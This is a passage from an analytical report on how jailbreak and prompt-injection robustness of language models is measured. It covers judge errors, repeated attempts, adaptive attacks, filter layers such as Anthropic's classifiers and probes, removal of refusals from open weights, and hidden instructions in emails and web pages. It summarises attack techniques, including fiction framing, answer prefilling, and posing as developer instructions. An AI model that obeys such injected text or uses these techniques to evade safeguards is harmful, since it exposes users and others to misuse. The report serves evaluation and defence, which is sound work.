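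FAR.AI's test contains only harmful requests, so it does not measure over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that does. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that applies common disguise techniques. Its score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless requests of the same type, with more weight on refusals. It tests closed models through their developers' services and open models without safety classifiers, so a closed model's advantage may come partly from its filters.

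### Errors by the judges

All of these tests are too large for people to read every answer, so they rely on automated judges. If the true attack success rate is t, a judge that misses a share m of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others will report:

measured rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

In FAR.AI's test, a language model acting as judge counted an answer as a success only if it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the judge missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If those errors were spread evenly, a composite would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

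The problem is worse in biology, where the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If these misses were spread evenly, a composite that worked on every biological request would have a measured success rate of about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses cannot be entirely even, because the judge found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, they may partly explain why it found none on the four newer models.

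The judge's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown. The hand-labelled set included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real jailbreak, so they can't show how often the judge misses one. The labellers first marked five of GPT-5.5's answers as jailbreaks, all of which the judge had rated safe. They reversed those labels after a second review in which they could not see the earlier verdicts. The set contained no answers from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

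People also checked only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. The counts therefore measure how often safeguards fail, but not how much harm the answers could do.

The judge that Maple and colleagues used made the opposite error, flagging many safe answers as unsafe. If a judge has the same error rates on plain and disguised requests, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f), where m is the share of unsafe answers it misses and f is the share of safe answers it flags. These errors make a model look less affected by disguises than it is. But answers to disguised requests are harder to judge, and extra false alarms on those answers would widen the measured gap instead.

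MLCommons had limited data for checking this. Its reference set of 859 answers came from only 15 requests and did not cover two of the attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well (0.88 on the final judgement), but one person labelled all the others. The developers removed one attack from the results after finding that the judge could not handle it.

The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the answers in three ways. The simplest method counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a language model that follows written criteria, including how specific and convincing the answer is. The table shows success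 rates in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Nested fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation is the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the least successful by the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna 7B's answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

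The other disagreements are harder to settle because the researchers had no human labels for most of the answers. They also used a different model from the one the written criteria were validated for. The table therefore shows that the judges disagree, but does not establish which of them is right about fiction and persuasion.

### Trying more than once

A benchmark that sends each request once underestimates what an attacker can do with repeated attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all released in November 2026. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%, respectively.

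If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a 1.4% success rate per attempt gives about a 13% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts, 51% after 50 and 76% after 100. At 5.7%, the chance is 44% after 10 attempts and more than 99% after 100. A low success rate per attempt can therefore still make success likely for someone who keeps trying for an afternoon.

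Real attempts are unlikely to be independent with equal chances, though. As with any average failure rate, 1.4% could hide a few requests that nearly always get through. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by treating p as unknown and giving it a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves set by two numbers, α and β. When p varies across requests according to such a curve, the average chance of success within k attempts is:

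1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which standard software can compute. The table compares invented cases that all have an average of 1.4% for one attempt.

| How the chance of success varies across requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% for every request | 1.4% | 13.2% | 75.6% |
| Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 7 | 1.4% | 8.8% | 24.3% |
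| 14% for a tenth of requests, zero for the others | 1.4% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 70% for one request in 50, zero for the others | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The 76% is therefore the highest of these estimates, and the true figure for a typical request could be much lower. In the last case, repeated attempts hardly help, but anyone who makes one of the vulnerable requests gets an answer almost at once. A benchmark would have to report how successes are distributed across requests to show which case applies.

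Attackers differ as well. Gray Swan reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 participants in its November 2026 public competition, an average of about 1,260 each, with a success rate of 2.8% per attempt. If attempts were independent and each had a 2.8% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet only 1,179 participants, or 26%, ever succeeded. Either most participants gave up early, or success depended heavily on who was attacking. The average success rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

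Dependence between attempts can also make them more dangerous than the formula predicts, because an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt. But someone who keeps resending the same failed idea gains less than the formula predicts, and a developer can suspend an account after many suspicious requests.

Repeated attempts can sometimes work without any disguise. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, using settings that let its answers vary. When the model gave one answer per request, the judge with written criteria found no successes among the 50 requests. When it gave 100 answers per request, the judge found at least one success for half of them. Llama 2 7B Chat is an old, small model, and some of its answers were incoherent.

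Recent models did much better in a similar but shorter test. When Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 plain requests ten times, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. Disguises worked much better than repetition against Grok and Gemini.

Counting the best of many attempts also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers. By the same formula, a judge with that error rate would report at least one false success among 100 harmless answers about 90% of the time, if its errors were independent. A study that allows many attempts therefore needs either a much more accurate judge than a single-attempt study does or people to check the apparent successes.

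The number of attempts also affects comparisons between attacks. In the main test by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, an attack that keeps rewording the request could get up to 25 answers from the model, while nested fiction got one. On Vicuna, rewording succeeded on 64% of requests and nested fiction on 32%. When the researchers limited both attacks to five answers, rewording's success rate was 50 percentage points lower than nested fiction's. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewording attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

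### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 composites before the test began. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack based on the target's answers, because each needs its own resource-intensive search. They acknowledge that such methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks.

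In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Anthropic's models using 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The attacks drew 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 620 from Claude Fable 5. Nearly all of these came from attacks that persuaded the model or adapted to its refusals, while fixed disguises succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on either model.

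One of the adaptive campaigns against Fable 5 was incomplete, so comparing the two models' totals would be unfair. The two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full against both models succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% of the time against Fable 5. The rate was 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1, although a different model wrote the attacks in that round. As with Grok, the newer version did not do better on every measure.

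These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros for the same two models. FAR.AI looked for one fixed composite that works on most requests in a domain where a successful attack could cause mass harm. Franco counted every harmful answer across a much wider range of subjects, including misinformation and fraud, and let the attacker tailor each attack to its request. A fixed search can fail to find a universal jailbreak for a model that still gives hundreds of harmful answers to attackers who adapt.

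Skilled people may also find universal jailbreaks that a fixed search misses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies described two years of testing with most of the leading developers. His team had found jailbreaks in every frontier model it tested, although new safeguards had made the work much harder. This record is a reason to expect universal jailbreaks in the models FAR.AI tested until a team with similar skill and time has looked and found none. It isn't proof, because those models are newer.

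Published defences have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defence could get past most of the defences tested, including many that had seemed nearly unbreakable in their original tests. A low success rate for fixed attacks therefore shows only that those attacks fail, though a high rate is good evidence that a model is vulnerable. Training against known techniques can produce a low rate and still leave a model open to other kinds of attack.

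Gray Swan's approach falls between fixed and adaptive testing. Its benchmarks reuse attacks from competitions in which people adapt to the models they are attacking. These attacks are likely to be stronger than ones copied from old papers, but a new model is still tested on attacks developed against other models. The competitions are closer to the real threat. In November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

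Testing models over longer conversations can also change which one looks safest. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The two tests ranked the models differently and exposed different weaknesses. The Leaderboard's scripted follow-ups cover only a small part of what can happen in a conversation, and MLCommons tests only single turns.

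These scores can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from day to day, and cites this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around them. Such a change can block a jailbreak that worked during the test or enable one that failed, so a buyer who relies on a published score needs to know the test date as well as the model's name.

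## How much deployed protection comes from training and how much from filters

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested whole systems, so the result does not show that fine-tuning made either model robust. An attack on a hosted model can fail because the model refuses, because a filter blocks the request or the answer, or because the developer has closed the attacker's account. To find out how much training contributes, researchers have to turn off the other protections or test a model without them.

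### The layers around a hosted model

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five kinds of safeguard. Developers can remove dangerous material from the pre-training data, fine-tune the model, monitor its use, control who has access, and test it before release to decide what protection it needs. The first two change the model itself. Monitoring and access control depend on somebody running the model as a service.

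A disguised request to a hosted model can meet up to four layers:

1. An input filter reads the request and may block it.
2. The model answers or refuses.
3. An output filter reads the answer as the model writes it and may cut it off.
4. A monitor looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, and the developer may restrict or close the account.

Monitoring and account bans can help even when they miss the first harmful answer, because they make it harder to keep searching for prompts that work. If a developer closed each account after 100 suspicious requests, an attacker who needed 10,000 attempts would need 100 accounts. Red-teaming programmes invite people to keep attacking, so their results usually don't measure this protection.

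OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar combination as "defense in depth". OpenAI sandboxes models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protection against large-scale misuse at release. The sandboxes guard against a model's own misbehaviour, so the layers relevant to disguised requests are alignment, the safeguards that block content, and monitoring. OpenAI adds to these layers as its models become more capable. In September, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which requires stronger safeguards.

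### When two layers multiply their protection

The chance that an attack gets past both the model's training and a filter is:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(filter fails | model fails)

Suppose attackers send 1,000 disguised requests. The model alone would answer 100 of them, and the filter alone would miss 50. If the failures are independent, the failure rates multiply, so the filter misses 5% of the 100 requests that the model would answer, and five get through. But if the model would answer all 50 requests that the filter misses, 50 get through, and the model's training adds no protection beyond the filter's.

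A model and its filter can easily fail on the same request. A disguise that hides the harm from the model may also hide it from the filter, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. Attackers can also deliberately combine a technique that works on the model with one that works on the filter. If the bookshop adds a filter that searches replies for the murderer's name, the filter will catch a diary entry that includes it. But a customer who also asks for every character to have a nickname may get past both the model and the filter.

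### How Anthropic trains its filters

The most detailed public evidence on filters comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained an input filter and an output filter from a written list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the list blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry. The training has four steps:

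1. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests for every category on the list, with both harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated tools translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts, using known jailbreak techniques alone and in combination.
3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including long attacks and attacks spread over several turns.
4. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless material and fine-tunes a smaller or similar-sized language model to tell harmful text from harmless text.

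The output filter estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

These filters were themselves fine-tuned on disguised requests, including composites, so their success is evidence that such training can generalise, at least when the model has an easier job. A filter only has to label text, not follow the user's instructions, which removes much of the conflict between objectives that Wei and colleagues blamed for jailbreaks. Its developer can also make it stricter by changing one threshold, without retraining the assistant.

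### Results with and without filters

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled prompts that people had written while attacking the filtered system, and ran them with different layers in place.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Training stopped about an eighth of the attacks that worked without it, and the filters stopped about 96% of the rest. A second test, on attacks about chemical weapons, had similar results. It used 5,681 disguised prompts whose techniques were missing from the augmented training data, and kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attacks by itself and more than 95% with improved filters.

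Filters provided nearly all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's protection against disguised requests in these tests. But both tests left out the plain requests that training handles best. The people who wrote the first set of prompts were also attacking a safety-trained model, so they had reason to avoid wording it would refuse. And because the researchers added the filters to a safety-trained model, the results do not show how many more attacks would have got past the filters without that training. Other training can also protect better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. MixAT gave a much smaller model far more protection, but made it refuse many harmless requests.

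People found the filters hard to beat as well. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that standard. Many of the best results exploited the automated grading, for instance with answers long enough to match its criteria.

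A well-trained filter can still fail if it is deployed badly. One attack that seemed universal depended on a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success is worth to an attacker. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a dangerous project has ten steps, each needs a detailed answer, and each answer has an independent 60% chance, the chance of getting all ten is:

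0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This calculation is a stricter version of their model, which also allows partly detailed answers. The independence assumption is doubtful because a technique that works on one question often works on related ones. Still, the calculation explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which remove this obstacle.

The main drawback was over-refusal. The version that people attacked for thousands of hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it. The improved chemical weapons filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. The extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

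### The 2026 filters

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported two ways around filters that check inputs and outputs separately. An attacker can scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model write its answer in terms that look harmless to anyone who has not read the prompt. They therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. Glukhov and colleagues' proof about encoded text does not apply to this kind of filter.

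Such disguises can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A filter can therefore reduce harm even when an attack gets past it, by forcing the attacker to use a disguise that makes the model less competent. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

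An exchange classifier takes a lot of computation because it processes the whole conversation with a second language model. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues run a probe before the classifier, using activations that the assistant already produces. For one open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe is tricky because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge it token by token. A diary entry that names the murderer in its last line is harmless until then, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the earlier lines too. The researchers instead used a weighted loss:

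loss = Σ wₜ · Lₜ, where wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the probe's harmfulness score at token t, averaged over 16 tokens, and Lₜ is the probe's error at that token. If the score is −4 early in the diary entry and 2 near the name, the later token gets about 400 times (e⁶) as much weight. The probe therefore learns mainly from the part of the answer it scores as most harmful.

The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks by people whose work was absent from its training data. Kirch and colleagues' probes did much worse on unfamiliar attack methods, but they used only the prompt to predict whether an attack would succeed. Cunningham and colleagues' probe can also use the model's answer, and it was trained on far more data. However, it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

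In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The decision on those exchanges depends on a combined score:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

The combination worked better than either part alone. The two parts' scores were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that their errors overlap less. This supports combining filters that work in different ways, but it does not show that the filters' errors are independent of each other or of the assistant's own refusals.

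The table compares four versions. A serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Filter system | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious breaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
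| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The separate filters used in 2025 added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, while the final system adds less than 1%. It also refuses only about one request in 2,000, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day would still block 50,000 of them.

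The gain in robustness is less certain because serious breaks were rare. At the third system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 breaks on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the first system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The models behind the filters also changed between tests, as did some of the questions and rewards.

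Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found four attacks that answered all eight questions on the first system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one on the second, after 100 hours. They found none on the third or final system, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that it resists casual attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists experts with the same tools.

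### Testing training by itself

Outsiders cannot switch off the filters around a closed model, but they can distinguish some of the model's refusals from those of the filters. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's interface in the Safety Index it launched in December 2026. It runs open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. This makes the index a reasonable guide to what an attacker would face, but less useful for comparing the training of open and closed models.

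Even a count of refusals at the interface cannot fully isolate the effect of training. Suppose a filter blocks 60 of 100 disguised requests before the model reads them, and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40. It refused 75% of the requests that reached it, but without the filter it might have refused anywhere from 30 to 90 of the 100, because its response to the 60 blocked requests is unknown. If the interface blocks answers instead, a block may mean that the model had already begun to comply.

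Two tests by FAR.AI come closer to showing how well training protects a model without filters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request, but in *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests with three attacks, one of which relied on an interface feature as well as wording. They used DeepSeek's official service, so any filters there also failed. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, whereas Claude Opus 4 did not when requests were disguised to get past Anthropic's filters.

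The same model had a negative resilience gap in the MLCommons benchmark, which used published attacks. FAR.AI's testers instead looked for attacks that would work on this model. A model can therefore have no measurable resilience gap and still have almost no protection against someone who looks for a weakness.

The second test is less informative about disguised requests. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, reported that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of plain requests and on up to 99.4% when they used an interface feature to supply the start of its answer. Qi and colleagues called this weakness shallow alignment. A company that hosts the model can disable the feature, but anyone who runs the weights can use it.

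The harm from a failed refusal depends on what the model can do, and disguising a request cannot give the model an ability it lacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Kimi's developer had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish the model's weights. FAR.AI's success rates do not show how well the reduction worked, because a model can comply with a request and still give poor help.

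A model's willingness to help with cyberattacks is different from its ability to carry them out. In an evaluation of the earlier Kimi K3 by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, published by the US standards agency NIST, the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

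### How long experts need

The time skilled attackers need to break a model is a measure of how well the whole system protects it. Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. These figures describe an earlier generation of safeguards, and Davies calls the measure rough.

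He attributes the improvement to targeted work by developers, including separate classifiers and extra training. In a competition his team ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust, so developers cannot expect the problem to disappear as models get smarter.

The effort also varied within a single model, from about five hours for attacks involving a narrow set of biological requests to about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Domain-specific filters would produce such a gap, though training aimed at biology could contribute to it. Attacks on the latest models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to five hours. In 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise reported more than a hundredfold difference in the cost of attacking four hosted models.

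Seven hours is a serious obstacle for a curious individual but much less of one for a determined group. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, but the operator of a hosted service can respond by updating its filters. Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for already downloaded copies of an open model.

### The case for training

On this evidence, training is the weaker layer against disguised requests. Filters did much better, and developers can update them faster.

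Training still has two practical advantages over filters. First, it adds no separate computation to each request, unless the model has to write extra reasoning before it answers. This matters less now that a good filter can add less than 1% to the computation needed to run a model. Second, trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they are copied along with the model. But people with the weights can remove them. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), which examines terrorist misuse of AI, calls this the "abliteration" problem, after the ablation of refusal directions that Coalson and Hong studied.

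The usefulness of trained refusals in an open model therefore depends on who is attacking. They offer little protection against someone who runs the model and wants its help with a crime. They can still protect an honest company that runs the model for customers, because a hostile customer can send requests but cannot change the weights.

Training also covers more subjects than filters do. Anthropic's classifiers in these tests were built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A disguised request for help with fraud would pass through them, and only other filters, if there were any, or the model's own refusal could stop it. This may be one reason Franco got hundreds of harmful answers from Claude Fable 5. Broader filters could cover some of the other subjects, but they would have to classify many more borderline requests, and each added category would bring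 more false refusals.

The two layers also depend on each other. Cunningham and colleagues' probe works only if the assistant's activations carry usable information about harm. They also suggest training models to resist instructions to obscure their answers, which would give the filters clearer text to classify. Ball and colleagues' proof about fast filters is another reason to improve the model itself. A business that downloads an open model gets the trained refusals with the weights but has to add any filters, monitoring and account controls itself.

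## Web applications built on aligned models

Many companies that put a language model on their website rent it from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or download an open one, and write the software that connects it to customers, databases and the Web. These connections give disguised instructions more ways to reach the model, and sometimes the person using the application is the victim.

### Who writes the text a model reads

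Suppose the bookshop's assistant can now search the catalogue, read customer reviews, look up orders and send email. When a customer asks a question, the shop's software sends the model the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions, followed by the customer's message. If the model calls a tool, such as catalogue search, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

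| Part of the application | Who writes or controls it | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the provider's filters | Provider | Provider |
| System prompt | Developer | Developer and provider |
| Messages | User | User, developer and provider |
| Tools and their permissions | Developer | Developer |
| Reviews, web pages, emails and files | Almost anyone | Often nobody before the model reads them |

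A user's disguised request arrives in the messages, where the developer can log it, while an instruction hidden in a review or web page reaches the model through a tool. A customer who asked for a summary of the reviews may see only the summary, and the hidden text may be invisible even to someone who opens the page.

Agents that operate a web browser are especially exposed. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) lists their usual tools, which fetch pages, read files and browsing history, send requests to websites and interact with the open page. Each tool moves data between zones with different levels of trust. An agent that reads a stranger's page and can also use the customer's email account could carry instructions from the page to the account and send private data from the account back to the stranger.

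### Harmful requests through another company's product

Users can send disguised harmful requests to any product built on a general-purpose model. For example, the model behind a bookshop's assistant can answer chemistry questions that the shop has no use for. How well the product resists such requests depends largely on which model the developer chose and which of the provider's filters come with it.

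Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for access. Two applications built on the same trained weights could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist the same disguised request.

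Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with using the model through the programming interface without a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same for their shared model. Developers who use the interface have to write such instructions themselves. The instructions made no clear difference in multi-turn tests on election manipulation, where the share of appropriate responses was 90% without Anthropic's system prompt and 88% with it, well within the margin of error.

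The election tests also included disguised requests. When a user asked for a scene from a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well outside the story. Another user kept reframing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but in doing so it described how to put such a list together.

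If the application gives the model tools, a model that fails to refuse a harmful request can act on it. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with a coding agent's tools, but without the filters it uses in production, on 61 malicious requests, each run ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time, and it helped with 98.4% of permitted requests. It refused 85.7% of 112 malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. These tests covered malicious tasks in general, and good disguises would probably lower the refusal rates.

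Monitoring may also work less well in a third-party product. AI4I (2026) found that adaptive attacks on frontier models usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, which leaves little time to notice a pattern. The provider may not know which of the bookshop's customers sent a request unless the shop tells it, which makes it hard for the provider to close one person's account.

Unlike the operator of a general chatbot, the bookshop can block everything unrelated to books with little inconvenience to honest customers. Attackers would then have to make both the request and the answer look like bookshop business.

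### Instructions hidden in outside content

In indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, the attacker never interacts with the application directly. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing the reader's assistant to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

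Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against this attack. People forward messages all the time, and an assistant that refused to would be useless. The instruction is harmful only because a stranger wrote it, so even a model that could recognize every dangerous request from its content could still obey. The model has to judge who is entitled to give the instruction.

### Training a model to rank instructions

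*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access, and the paper proposes that models should likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then text from tools and outside sources.

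Training for this needs examples in which instructions conflict and examples in which they do not. In the bookshop, a customer who asks for recommendations in Welsh does not conflict with a system prompt about selling books, so the right answer follows both. If a review tells the assistant to email the customer's address to a stranger, the right answer is whatever the assistant would have said had the review not contained that instruction. In simplified notation, the loss for such an example is:

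loss = −log π( y* | s, u, d + i )

Here, s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, d is a document and i is an instruction inserted into it. The target y* is a good answer to the same conversation without i. Lowering the loss teaches the model to act as if i were not there. The examples without conflict keep the model from ignoring its users, much as harmless requests that resemble harmful ones keep a model from refusing too readily in refusal training.

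*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data also teach models to prioritize system and user instructions, because models mostly see those instructions obeyed, and that text wrongly labelled as coming from the system or user therefore gains influence. A developer who pastes a web page into the user's message gives the page the same priority as the user's instructions, and the training then helps an attacker who has put instructions in the page.

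Figures from OpenAI suggest that models resist direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, better than attacks hidden in outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, compared with 3.77% of hidden attacks. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, so the 75-fold gap is only a rough guide. OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

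The ranking also leaves some cases open. A user who asks an assistant to deal with an inbox wants it to act on some of the requests in the emails. A colleague's email asking for the sales figures has the same rank as an attacker's email asking for them, so the assistant has to work out which one the user would want it to obey. Even where the ranking is clear, training only makes the assistant less likely to obey outside text. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

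### What public competitions found

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest early test, a competition, in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 22 models running 44 simulated applications, each with its own tools and rules. Nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break the rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The table gives success rates in per cent by session, and a session could include several attempts.

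| Type of violation | Direct attacks by the user | Attacks hidden in outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| All, including conflicting objectives | 5.7 | 27.1 |

The gap between direct and hidden attacks was widest for actions and narrowest for content. We would expect this pattern if refusal training mainly protects against harmful content, but the comparison was not controlled, because participants chose which scenarios to attack and how.

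In one scenario, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14, too young to buy a gun legally. Successful attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet posed as new instructions from the developer, imitated the model's own reasoning or falsely indicated that a new session had begun. These attacks made the order appear to come from someone entitled to give it, or to have already passed a check, without making the gun look harmless.

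Letting the model reason before acting helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all, so this competition provides little evidence that extra thinking time is enough.

The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly every scenario. These rates are high partly because the organizers had selected attacks that worked. But the attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, so attackers do not need access to the exact model they want to hijack.

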